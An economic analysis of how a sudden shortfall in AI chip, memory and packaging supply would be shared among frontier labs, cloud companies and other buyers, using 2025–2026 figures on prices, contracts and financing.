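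If the two labs didn't outbid anyone and took the same 20% cut as other buyers, they would get 0.48 units and finish the year with 0.68, which is 15% below plan, compared with 13% for the world's stock as a whole. They would do slightly worse than average because they are growing fast, so more of the computing power they planned to have by the end of the year was going to come from new chips and less from chips they already had.

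To get back to plan, the two labs have to win another 0.12 units from other buyers. If one unit is 16 million H100-equivalents, that is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, more than either lab was using at the end of 2025.

It helps the labs that other buyers can keep running the chips they already have. Those buyers start with 0.8 units of computing power and still add 1.0 after the labs have taken what they need, so their total more than doubles. They lose planned growth, which a company will probably give up more readily than chips already serving its customers.

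But the calculation treats all the other buyers as equally willing to give way. Suppose that some of them, such as Meta's advertising business or the other three leading labs, also refuse to cut back. If they had planned on a share *r* of the new chips, the buyers who do give way lose

*x* ÷ (1 − *s* − *r*)

With *s* and *r* both at 30%, that comes to 50%. The weakest buyers would get half the new chips they had planned on.

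### Whether the labs can afford it

For the two labs to stay on plan, the price of computing power has to rise until the other buyers have cut their purchases by 29%. If a 1% price rise makes those buyers cut back by about 1%, the price has to rise by 40%. If they cut back by only 0.5%, it has to nearly double. Both responses are invented, but they give an idea of how much more the labs might have to pay for everything they buy at market prices.

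In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year deals, according to the share prospectus quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That is roughly half of its total spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at nearly $10 billion. If short-term prices rose another 40%, the quarterly bill would increase by $2.0 billion, and if they nearly doubled, it would increase by $4.8 billion.

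Anthropic could pay either amount for some time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it had quarterly revenue of $17 billion, and $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But the expensive compute hurt it. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on the short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. It also needs cash for the roughly $895 billion it has committed to spend, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

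OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown fast enough to support much larger bids. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This difference in accounting affects the comparison between the labs more than the growth rate.

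A lab can also get chips without paying the full price upfront. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for Anthropic. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company set up solely for this transaction. The company buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors.

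Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and must then cover what the supported investors are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no such support and is repaid last. It carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported part. That lower rate also reflects being repaid first, so Broadcom's promise is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points.

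Anthropic announced the wider building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres at five sites. Google will cover part of the rent if Fluidstack, the company leasing them, stops paying. So investors were willing to lend almost $50 billion for a programme more than five times the lab's annualised revenue at the time. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing power.

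That conclusion may be less secure in a supply shock. Broadcom and Google offered their support because it helped them get more TPUs into use. When buyers are competing for every chip, a supplier can sell its whole output without taking on a lab's debts, so it has less reason to offer support. But the racks serve as collateral and would be worth more in a shortage, which would make the loan safer. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. The debt pays out in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so a late delivery would postpone the borrowing but wouldn't by itself cancel it.

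The labs also depend on cloud companies' money, because these companies often have to pay for the hardware first. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and noted that even this wasn't enough to meet demand for compute. These companies would have little spare cash flow to absorb a large rise in chip prices, although they could borrow or pass the cost on.

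### Colossus 1 and the market for chips already running

Anthropic has also shown that a lab can bid for chips somebody else is already using. By early 2026 it was so short of capacity that it tightened subscribers' usage limits at peak hours (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2.

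Colossus 1 was existing supply. Epoch AI dates its first 100,000 H100-equivalents to September 2024. By the time of the deal it had about 300,000, enough to increase Anthropic's computing power by a quarter from its level at the end of 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a cheaper first two months, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. That comes to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing in all of 2025.

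If Anthropic were getting only Colossus 1, it would be paying about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The actual price is lower because the deal includes some of Colossus 2. Still, a one-year contract for an H100 cost about $2.35 an hour that spring, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

The formulas for new chips leave this out. In the running example, other buyers also hold 0.8 units of older chips at the start of the year. If the labs can bid for those as well, the missing 0.4 units come out of a planned total of 2.2, and other buyers end the year 18% below plan. That looks easier to absorb than losing 29% of their new chips. Moving a working data centre to a new tenant is also much quicker than building one. Anthropic's capacity at the two sites was due to build up within two months of the deal.

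Three things limit how much the labs could rely on this. Getting another 0.12 units this way would take about six deals the size of Colossus 1, and few owners have a data centre like that to spare. Either side can also end the xAI agreement with 90 days' notice, so in a sudden shortage SpaceX could take the chips back or ask for more money. Finally, some owners won't sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for computing power and Mark Zuckerberg turned him down, according to *硅谷AI现状*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

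### Rising rents and the buyers under pressure

The price of renting an H100 normally falls as newer chips appear. The hourly rent on a one-year contract fell from about $3 in 2023 to just over $2 in 2024. It later rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by 华尔街见闻. Epoch AI estimates that GPU rents rose about 30% in early 2026 and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

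Later prices are harder to compare. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions at smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price, from a preliminary sample of 36 listings, was $3.53. Neither figure covers the same contracts as the SemiAnalysis series, so dividing $2.74 by $1.70 wouldn't give a reliable rate of increase. But both are well above the 2025 low.

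Smaller buyers face stricter contract terms as well as higher hourly rates. Some cloud companies now ask startups for multiyear contracts with up to 30% of the value paid in advance, and some want another company to guarantee the payments. A startup that could afford an extra dollar an hour may be unable to commit to three years of spending. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that companies that resell leased computing capacity were finding it harder to get enough, and that some had begun to buy chips themselves.

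Yet brokers also say some AI startups are quietly trying to pass on rented servers they no longer need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. This could mean the market is easing, or that startups which signed long contracts to be safe now have capacity that is worth more to someone else. Either way, some buyers outside the leading labs are willing to give up chips, which outbidding requires. We can't tell from the brokers' accounts how many chips are involved.

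### Whether the labs have been gaining chips

If the leading labs can outbid others, their computing power should be growing faster than the world's, measured here by the computing power of new chips sold. That is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, though they aren't statistically significant. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

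The labs pay rent on all the chips they use, old and new, while the 2.5-fold figure covers only new sales. To compare the two sets of figures, suppose 2026 sales are 2.5 times the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025. Adding about 33 million to a stock of 20 million would multiply the stock by about 2.6.

Spending also rises with prices, so in a year of rising rents, growth in spending overstates how many chips a lab has gained. The world's stock grew 2.6-fold, so Anthropic increased its share unless the average price it pays for computing power rose by more than about 50%. For OpenAI, the threshold is about 15%. Rents for new contracts rose by 30% or more, but both labs hold older contracts, so their average prices probably rose by less. Anthropic therefore probably gained share, but it's less clear whether OpenAI did.

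There is also a bias in the other direction, because newer chips do more work for the money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023. In 2025 this clearly mattered more than prices. OpenAI's cloud bill rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, while its computing power rose about 4.5-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Part of that gap arises because the bill covers the whole year, while capacity is measured at the end of it. But the gap still makes it more likely that OpenAI was gaining share in 2026 too.

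In a 20% shortfall, the labs would have to take chips that other companies had budgeted for and in some cases already promised to their own customers. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with rich labs outbidding other buyers, but also with the simpler explanation that these labs ordered more of a growing supply.

### When the labs bid against one another

Of the five leading labs, the running example protects only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI are part of "everyone else", so the 29% loss could fall on them too.

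The five labs account for 45% of the planned new chips, so in principle all of them could stay on plan if the other buyers gave up 36% of theirs. But nobody ensures that the least valuable uses lose chips first. Each lab bids for itself, and the easiest chips to get may belong to another lab. The clearest case is Colossus 1, where Anthropic gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents and xAI gave up nearly half of what it had been using at the end of 2025, so the five labs' total didn't change. xAI could spare them because it was expanding Colossus 2, which now has about 1.5 million. If new chips had been short, it might have needed Colossus 1 for itself.

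Alderson notes that Google also rents capacity from xAI, even though it owns more AI computing power than any other company. So two of the richest labs have sought extra chips from the same seller. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent from several of the same cloud companies, and both are trying to reserve capacity years ahead. In September, Parekh (2026, *AI*) put OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion. When two buyers of that size want the same chips, a higher bid from one mostly raises the price for the other without increasing the number of chips.

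How much this weakens the argument depends on what drives AI progress. If the date of the next large advance depends on whichever lab is ahead, one lab keeping its chips may be enough. If progress depends on several labs trying different ideas and learning from each other's results, a shortage in which one lab keeps its chips at the expense of the other four would still slow progress.

### How the room for outbidding shrinks

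The more the leading labs outbid other buyers, the fewer chips those buyers have left to give up. Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that hold 20% of the world's stock and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

Their share of *new* chips rises sooner. At those growth rates, it is always one and a half times their share of the stock at the start of the year. For each year of the illustration, the table shows the effect of a 20% shortfall in that year, assuming earlier years had gone to plan. The price column assumes that other buyers cut their purchases by about 1% for each 1% rise in price, which keeps their total spending constant.

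| Year of the shortfall | Labs' share of stock at the start | Labs' planned share of new chips | Loss to everyone else | Price compared with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 29% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 36% | 53% | 43% | 1.75 times |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | 69% | 3.25 times |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | 100% | no price is high enough |

For the first three years, the two labs could buy all the new chips they planned to at a price that looks bearable. In the fourth year they could still do so in theory, but the price would more than triple, and other buyers would have to give up over two thirds of their new chips. In the fifth year, the labs would fall at least 16% short of their planned new chips even if they bought every chip in the world.

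Epoch AI calls its illustration naïve, and the real dates could easily be different. The labs' room to grow would last longer if their growth slowed towards the industry's, and run out sooner if the other three leading labs also grew faster than the industry. The labs could also keep some room by getting the whole industry to build faster, but capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the top labs grow only as fast as total supply, sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling that spending every year.

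## Long-term contracts for memory and packaging

The calculations so far assume that every new chip goes to the highest bidder once a shortage begins. But by 2026 buyers had reserved much of the world's memory and packaging years in advance, often under contracts that limit how much a later shortage can change the price. A lab that urgently needs more can bid only for the unreserved supply, which could shrink by two thirds in a 20% shortfall.

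### What the buyer commits to

Memory makers' older long-term agreements were only loosely binding. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in August 2026 that they lasted 12 months, couldn't force a customer to buy, and amounted to a handshake (박, 2026, *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*). Most of Micron's new contracts run until the end of 2030 and have no exit clause.

The new contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer agrees to buy a specific volume and pays for it even if it doesn't take delivery. The customer also has to put up money in advance. Micron expected $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit from the 16 agreements it had signed by June, according to the transcript in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. Customers pay for the memory separately as it arrives, and Micron returns the deposits, mostly in the second half of the contract. A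 customer that abandons its contract loses the deposit, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*.

The largest agreements set a floor and a ceiling for the price:

contract price = the market price, but never below the floor or above the ceiling

For existing products, the ceiling is roughly the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Micron hasn't published the floor, but says it would give a gross margin well above its best in any earlier cycle, which was a little over 60%. Micron's margin that spring was about 85%, so memory that sold for $100 cost about $15 to make. At a 62% margin, the same memory would sell for about $40. If costs don't change, the floor is therefore above 40% of the spring 2026 price.

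Suppose the market price is at the contract ceiling when a factory fire doubles the market price. A customer with one of these contracts still pays the old price for its committed volume. It pays the doubled price for anything beyond that, as buyers without contracts do for all their memory. The current price therefore applies only to uncommitted memory and to the few contracts whose price follows the market.

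The price ceiling helps accelerator designers less than buyers of ordinary server memory, because it applies only to existing products and Micron expects to negotiate higher prices for new ones. HBM changes generation every year or two, so a five-year agreement can reserve supply for a 2029 accelerator without setting the price of its memory.

### What the supplier owes if it can't deliver

In June, Micron's executives explained their customers' obligations at length but didn't discuss Micron's own obligations if a factory stops production. Ordinary contract law and common supply terms give some idea of what those would be.

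A force majeure clause excuses a seller when an event outside its control, such as an earthquake or a war, prevents delivery. A process that yields fewer working chips than planned usually wouldn't qualify. If nothing excuses the seller, the normal remedy in American law is the difference between the market price and the contract price. If the contract price is $100 and the market price rises to $300, a seller that diverts a unit from a contract customer to the open market gains $200 and owes $200 in damages, so it makes no extra money. However, supply contracts often cap the seller's liability, which could make diversion profitable. Even if the customer wins damages, it still lacks the memory it needs for its accelerators.

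When force majeure applies, the seller must still divide what it can make among its customers. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, requires the division to be "fair and reasonable" and lets the seller include regular customers who have no contract. Under the official commentary, a seller in doubt when prices have risen should favour its contract customers and divide supply evenly among them regardless of the price each pays, which is close to the opposite of price rationing.

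A contract can replace this default with a pro-rata clause, which cuts every customer's deliveries by the same percentage, or a priority clause, which puts one customer ahead of the others. Companies rarely publish such clauses, and Korean suppliers' contracts may fall under different law, so outsiders can't tell which rule would apply to most of the world's HBM.

### The contracts of 2026

Micron's 16 agreements cover about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its flash memory until 2030. Four are with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and the rest with smaller companies in the car industry. Fourteen of them guarantee about $100 billion, counting only the minimum volumes at the minimum prices. That is around $22 billion a year, while Micron's revenue was $41.5 billion in a single quarter that spring. The shares of volume are a better guide to how much memory customers have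 reserved, because the $100 billion is a minimum. Micron eventually wants about half or more of its revenue to come from such agreements.

By the end of July, Samsung had signed five-year deals with five leading data-centre customers and was in final talks with five more, according to *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026). In October, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reported commitments lasting three to five years.

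The "up to 70%" figure is probably the top of a range rather than an industry average, since Micron had committed only a fifth of its DRAM four months earlier. Deals signed since then may explain some of the gap.

For HBM, though, 70% may be too low. Micron had allocated all its 2026 supply by the end of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). By October 2026 it had also contracted most of its 2027 supply, at sharply higher prices (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*). In March, Micron expected to meet only about half to two thirds of demand for memory of all kinds in the medium term, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*.

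### A 20% shortfall with 70% committed

Suppose memory makers plan to produce 100 units and have committed 70 of them to customers with long-term contracts. An accident cuts output to 80. If the makers honour their contracts in full, they have 10 units left for everyone else, who had expected 30. Buyers without contracts lose two thirds of their supply. If the makers instead cut every buyer's supply by 20%, contract customers get 56 units and the others get 24.

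The formula for outbidding by the leading labs applies here too, with the committed share of output, *c*, in place of the labs' share of new chips. If a fraction *x* of output disappears, buyers without contracts lose

*x* ÷ (1 − *c*)

Nobody has to bid here, though. When *x* exceeds 1 − *c*, contract customers lose an average of 1 − (1 − *x*) ÷ *c*.

The table shows a 20% shortfall at different levels of commitment. The price column again assumes that uncommitted buyers keep their total spending constant.

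| Share of output committed | Loss to uncommitted buyers | Loss to contract customers | Price of uncommitted supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | no contracts | 1.25 times |
| 20% | 25% | none | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 40% | none | 1.67 times |
| 70% | 67% | none | 3 times |
| 80% | 100% | none | nothing left to buy |
| 95% | 100% | 16% | nothing left to buy |

Without contracts, a 25% price rise is enough to bring demand down to supply. With 70% committed under contract, the price of the rest has to triple, because a small group of buyers must make the whole cut in demand. If contract prices don't move, the average price across all 80 remaining units still rises by only 25%. The open-market price could therefore triple during a shortage while the price the largest buyers pay rises by a fairly small amount.

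The bottom row may be closest to the situation in HBM. In that case, suppliers can't fill every contract even if they sell nothing to buyers without one. Some contract customers would receive less than they were promised, and which ones would depend on the unpublished terms.

Many buyers have contracts for only part of what they need. If a buyer has covered a share *m* of its planned supply and gets an average deal on the rest, it loses

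(1 − *m*) × *x* ÷ (1 − *c*)

This is less than *x* only if *m* is greater than *c*, so in a market that is 70% committed, a buyer has to cover more than 70% of its needs to lose less than it would under pro-rata cuts. A buyer that has covered half loses a third of its supply.

Long-term contracts can also prevent the labs from using their money to avoid a shortage. In the running example, the world planned 2.0 units of new chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic planned to take 0.6 of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of all new chips were under contract but only half of the two labs' share was. If shipments fall to 1.6 units, 1.4 are already committed and 0.2 are left to buy. The labs have 0.3 under contract, so even if they buy all of the remaining 0.2, they get 0.5 units, a sixth less than planned. If no chips had been under contract, the labs could have got their full 0.6 units with a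 price rise of about 40%.

If contracts had covered the full 0.6 units, the labs would have stayed on plan without bidding. They would need about two thirds of their planned chips under contract before the shock to have any chance of staying on plan by outbidding others for the uncommitted chips.

If every contract had a pro-rata clause, the two labs would lose 20% of their new chips, the same as if they had outbid nobody, unless they could buy from other customers after the cut.

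A contract holder can also sell what it receives. If a lab values a chip more than the contract holder does, both gain from a resale, and the contract affects who profits but not who uses the chip. HBM is difficult to resell because memory makers increasingly work with a customer on a particular accelerator from design through testing to mass production. Computing time is much easier to pass on, as Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 showed. Contracts therefore probably do more to determine who gets memory than who uses the finished chips.

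### Packaging slots and 3-nanometre wafers

Nvidia has reportedly booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027. If TSMC lost a fifth of that capacity and still honoured Nvidia's booking in full, its other customers would lose over 40% of their share. Those customers supply Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so Google DeepMind and Anthropic could lose more of their chip supply than a lab that runs mainly on Nvidia hardware, regardless of how much money each has.

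That is the worst case. Nobody outside the two companies knows how firmly the booking binds TSMC, and designers have some alternatives. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, noted that outside firms such as Amkor can do CoWoS-style packaging. Some TPUs and Trainium chips also use EMIB, a competing method from Intel. But moving a finished design to another method would take time, so these alternatives would probably help more in a long shortage than in a sudden one.

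Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was becoming less of a constraint and wafers for TSMC's 3-nanometre process were becoming more of one. All the main accelerator families are moving to that process in 2026. TSMC lacks the factory space to meet demand over the next two years, so one customer can get more wafers only if another gets fewer. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" because it decides which customers get more.

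According to one model, AI accelerators and the processors and networking chips around them take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phones and PCs get most of the rest. If TSMC moved a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for phones in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs. Those chips would still need packaging and HBM, and the extra HBM would probably cost more than the contracted supply.

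In this account, TSMC has several reasons to favour AI customers. Their chips are larger and more complex, so they sell for more. AI has also driven most of TSMC's growth, while the phone market has little room to expand. AI customers can also show what they will need several years ahead, because the leading labs have already committed to buying so much computing power.

The first of these reasons is about price, so TSMC does consider who pays most. But the labs' commitments also help Nvidia and Google get wafers, even though none of the money goes to TSMC as a higher bid. A lab that had committed to renting computing power for five years would therefore probably improve its suppliers' place in the queue more than one that first offered cash during the shortage.

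### Why a supplier might refuse a higher bid

Micron deliberately keeps its share of the HBM market close to its share of the DRAM market. Its chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, told analysts that Micron wanted to support customers in every market, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*. Almost 40% of Micron's revenue comes from businesses outside data centres.

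According to TrendForce, HBM was the less profitable use of a wafer in 2026, so Micron gave up little profit by limiting it that year. The policy is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems. Keeping it when HBM is clearly more profitable would be stronger evidence.

Still, a supplier can have good commercial reasons to turn down the highest bid. Memory has a long history of gluts, and a carmaker that Micron stops supplying during a shortage may buy from Samsung during the next glut. Five years of guaranteed purchases also help justify building a new memory plant in a way that one very high bid for next month's output doesn't. And a supplier that sold everything to two or three AI companies would be in a weak position when renegotiating.

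These motives have affected who gets memory more than how much buyers pay. Phone and PC makers still faced the price rises of 2026 despite their long relationships with suppliers, and Micron's largest customers had to push for the price ceilings in their contracts. If a shortage made uncommitted memory three times as expensive as contracted memory, suppliers would have much more reason to look for ways around their commitments. None of the five-year deals has yet been through a real fall in supply.

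### Who holds the contracts

The labs seldom sign these contracts themselves. Nvidia and other chip designers arrange the HBM and packaging for their accelerators, and hyperscalers buy the finished accelerators and much of the ordinary server memory. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use.

The known signers of Samsung's long-term contracts are data-centre customers, and Micron says only that its large customers include data-centre companies. Han reports that "major AI companies" are signing alongside cloud providers, which could mean standalone labs or companies like Google and Meta that have their own labs. OpenAI came closer to a long-term contract than most labs in October 2025, when it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory for its Stargate data centres, though such letters usually aren't binding.

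A supplier's memory contract only indirectly protects a lab that rents its chips. If SK Hynix delivers every HBM stack it promised Nvidia, Nvidia can build its accelerators, but it can sell them to any customer its own contracts allow. Suppose instead that SK Hynix cuts deliveries to all its customers by 20%, and Nvidia has firm orders for 70% of its planned output. Nvidia could fill those orders completely and leave its other customers with a third of what they expected. A lab could then keep all its chips or lose most of them, depending on the contract between Nvidia and the lab's cloud provider.

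Google has more control than any other leading developer because it has its own accelerators and data centres, so it can direct the supply it has contracted for to Google DeepMind. But doing so leaves fewer TPUs for Anthropic.

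## How cloud companies divide their chips among labs and other users

A lab that rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, has to bid for them through a cloud company rather than directly with Nvidia or TSMC. The cloud company decides how many chips to buy and who gets to use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

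Labs find it harder to outbid other buyers when they have to go through a cloud company. In the running example, the two labs have to win 0.12 units of new chips from other buyers to stay on plan. If their cloud companies passed on only half of any extra chips they bought, and used the rest for their own products or other tenants, those companies would have to win 0.24 units, or 15% of all the new chips that ship that year.

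### How Google and Meta split their chips

Google has to divide its chips among the widest range of uses. In February 2026, on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said the year's AI spending was for frontier models at Google DeepMind, Google's own services and advertising, cloud customers, and smaller ventures such as the driverless-car company Waymo. The cloud customers range from ordinary businesses to outside labs with multi-year leases, including Anthropic.

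At a conference in March, Ashkenazi explained how the company chooses between them (Alphabet, 2026). Alphabet adds up what each part of the business needs, estimates what each investment would earn, and moves computing power if demand turns out to be higher elsewhere. Some of those returns are near and fairly certain, while others are years away. Frontier models are harder to assess this way because the whole company relies on them. Managers have to judge what DeepMind's research is worth because Alphabet doesn't allocate computing power to it by internal auction.

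Alphabet has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and Ashkenazi expected half or just over half to go there in 2026. DeepMind shares the other half with search and advertising, but part of Cloud's half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers.

DeepMind's own share is an estimate. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work takes about 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which gives

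0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

of Google's running chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 32% to 67%. Epoch AI describes much of this as guesswork. One piece of evidence is an Alphabet expense line, mostly for shared AI research, that came to $16.8 billion in 2025. It weakly suggests that DeepMind used around a million H100-equivalents for research and development, or about a quarter of Google's total. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at roughly 40%.

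Meta has disclosed even less. In early 2025 it said most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI, but this included spending on things other than AI, so it doesn't show how Meta divided its chips. In mid-2025 podcast commentators guessed that recommender systems took 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had 52% of the company's running chips at the end of that year, with a range of 33% to 81%. By then Meta had begun to emphasize frontier AI much more, so the lab's share may have risen since.

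The Google estimates roughly show how much depends on the company's choices. Suppose Google plans to divide 100 new chips as it divided its running chips in 2025: 46 for DeepMind's research and models, 21.5 for its other products and 32.5 for outside cloud customers. Then 20 of the 100 don't arrive.

| Whose chips Google protects | Loss to DeepMind | Loss to Google's other products | Loss to outside customers |
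|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| DeepMind's | none | 37% | 37% |
| Outside customers' | 30% | 30% | none |
| DeepMind's and outside customers' | none | 93% | none |
| Its other products' and outside customers' | 43% | none | none |

DeepMind could lose none of its new chips or more than two fifths of them in the same shortage, at the same market price. The fourth row is hardly realistic, because Google would have to stop almost all growth in the computing power behind Search and advertising. Google probably can't protect both DeepMind and its tenants unless it buys more chips.

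### Chips that run a lab's model but that the lab can't move

Some of the chips that run Claude or GPT models aren't available to Anthropic or OpenAI for training. Businesses can use these models through services that Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate, such as Amazon's Bedrock. The cloud company runs the model on its own machines, and the lab may get part of the revenue. But the lab may not control what those chips do, so it probably can't move them to a training run in a shortage.

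Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million that year as their share of revenue from such services. If the cloud companies kept 20% to 40% of that revenue, the services brought in between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion, out of Anthropic's total of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI's estimate is about $1 billion. Most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, so these services' share of its chips was smaller than their share of its revenue.

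Anthropic pays for this compute, and Epoch AI counts it in the lab's 1.19 million H100-equivalents. About 120,000 of those would therefore be hard to redirect. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Including them might raise the figure by up to 25%.

Ordinary leases give a lab much more control, since it can usually switch rented machines between serving customers and training. In writing about Amazon's building plans for 2025 to 2027, SemiAnalysis described Amazon as the only large cloud company whose AI business is mainly selling model output, while the others concentrate on multi-year leases of machines. An extra chip at Amazon might therefore help more people use Claude without giving Anthropic more computing power for research.

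Microsoft's incentives changed in April 2026, when it renegotiated its agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of the revenue from OpenAI's models on Microsoft's services. It now keeps all of that revenue, so it has more reason to use a scarce chip to serve those models itself than to rent the chip to OpenAI.

### What a cloud company gains from each use

Large labs are valuable customers because they sign for huge amounts of capacity years ahead. Google Cloud had $240 billion of signed but undelivered orders at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis forecast in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) that outside AI customers would bring in nearly $200 billion a year by the end of 2027, including sales of complete TPU systems. It estimated Gemini's annualised revenue at $12 billion in mid-2026.

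That comparison exaggerates the case for favouring outside customers, because it sets a forecast for late 2027 against a figure from mid-2026 and leaves out what Gemini does for Search and Google's other products. Still, Google's revenue from renting and selling AI chips has grown fast. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating margin rose to 36.2% (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Growth in Search slowed to 12%.

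Google's own services had a 41.9% margin at the end of 2025, compared with 30.1% for Cloud. But these margins measure profit per dollar of sales, not per chip. Search would probably keep most of its revenue if it lost a few of its chips, whereas Cloud loses a sale when it can't supply a chip to a customer. No company publishes how much the last chip adds in each use, which is the figure that matters for dividing chips. SemiAnalysis believes that extra chips still earn a good return in Meta's recommender systems.

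A cloud company may also own part of the lab. Google has agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, in a deal that includes five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. If a cloud company owns a fraction *q* of a lab and rents it a chip for *r*, and the chip adds *v* to the lab's value beyond the rent, the cloud gains

*r* + *q* × *v*

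In an invented example, a cloud company owns 10% of a lab and rents it a chip for $2.50 an hour, and the lab gains $2 an hour beyond the rent. The chip is then worth $2.70 an hour to the cloud company, so the stake changes its decision only if the chip's next-best use is worth between $2.50 and $2.70. A minority stake therefore gives the cloud company a fairly weak reason to favour a lab, and the capacity promised alongside the investment probably protects Anthropic more. Google also backs some of Anthropic's leases and debt, so it could lose money if a lack of chips left Anthropic unable to pay.

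Relying on one tenant is also risky. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, got 45% of its revenue from one customer and 20% from another in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says they are almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. A company in that position can't easily offend either customer, but it has good reason to give its next data centre to someone else. Ashkenazi said in March that people always ask her whether one or two customers make up Google Cloud's backlog. She said the growth comes from small AI labs as well as some of the largest companies.

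Buying more chips for everyone is also expensive. Alphabet planned to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and more than $300 billion in 2027 (Wheatley, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*). In the third quarter, it spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in, and it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June. Alphabet can raise large sums to outbid other chip buyers. But rent fixed in a multi-year lease won't rise when chips get more expensive, so Alphabet might have to bear part of the extra cost of chips it has already promised.

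### Refusals and queues at Google

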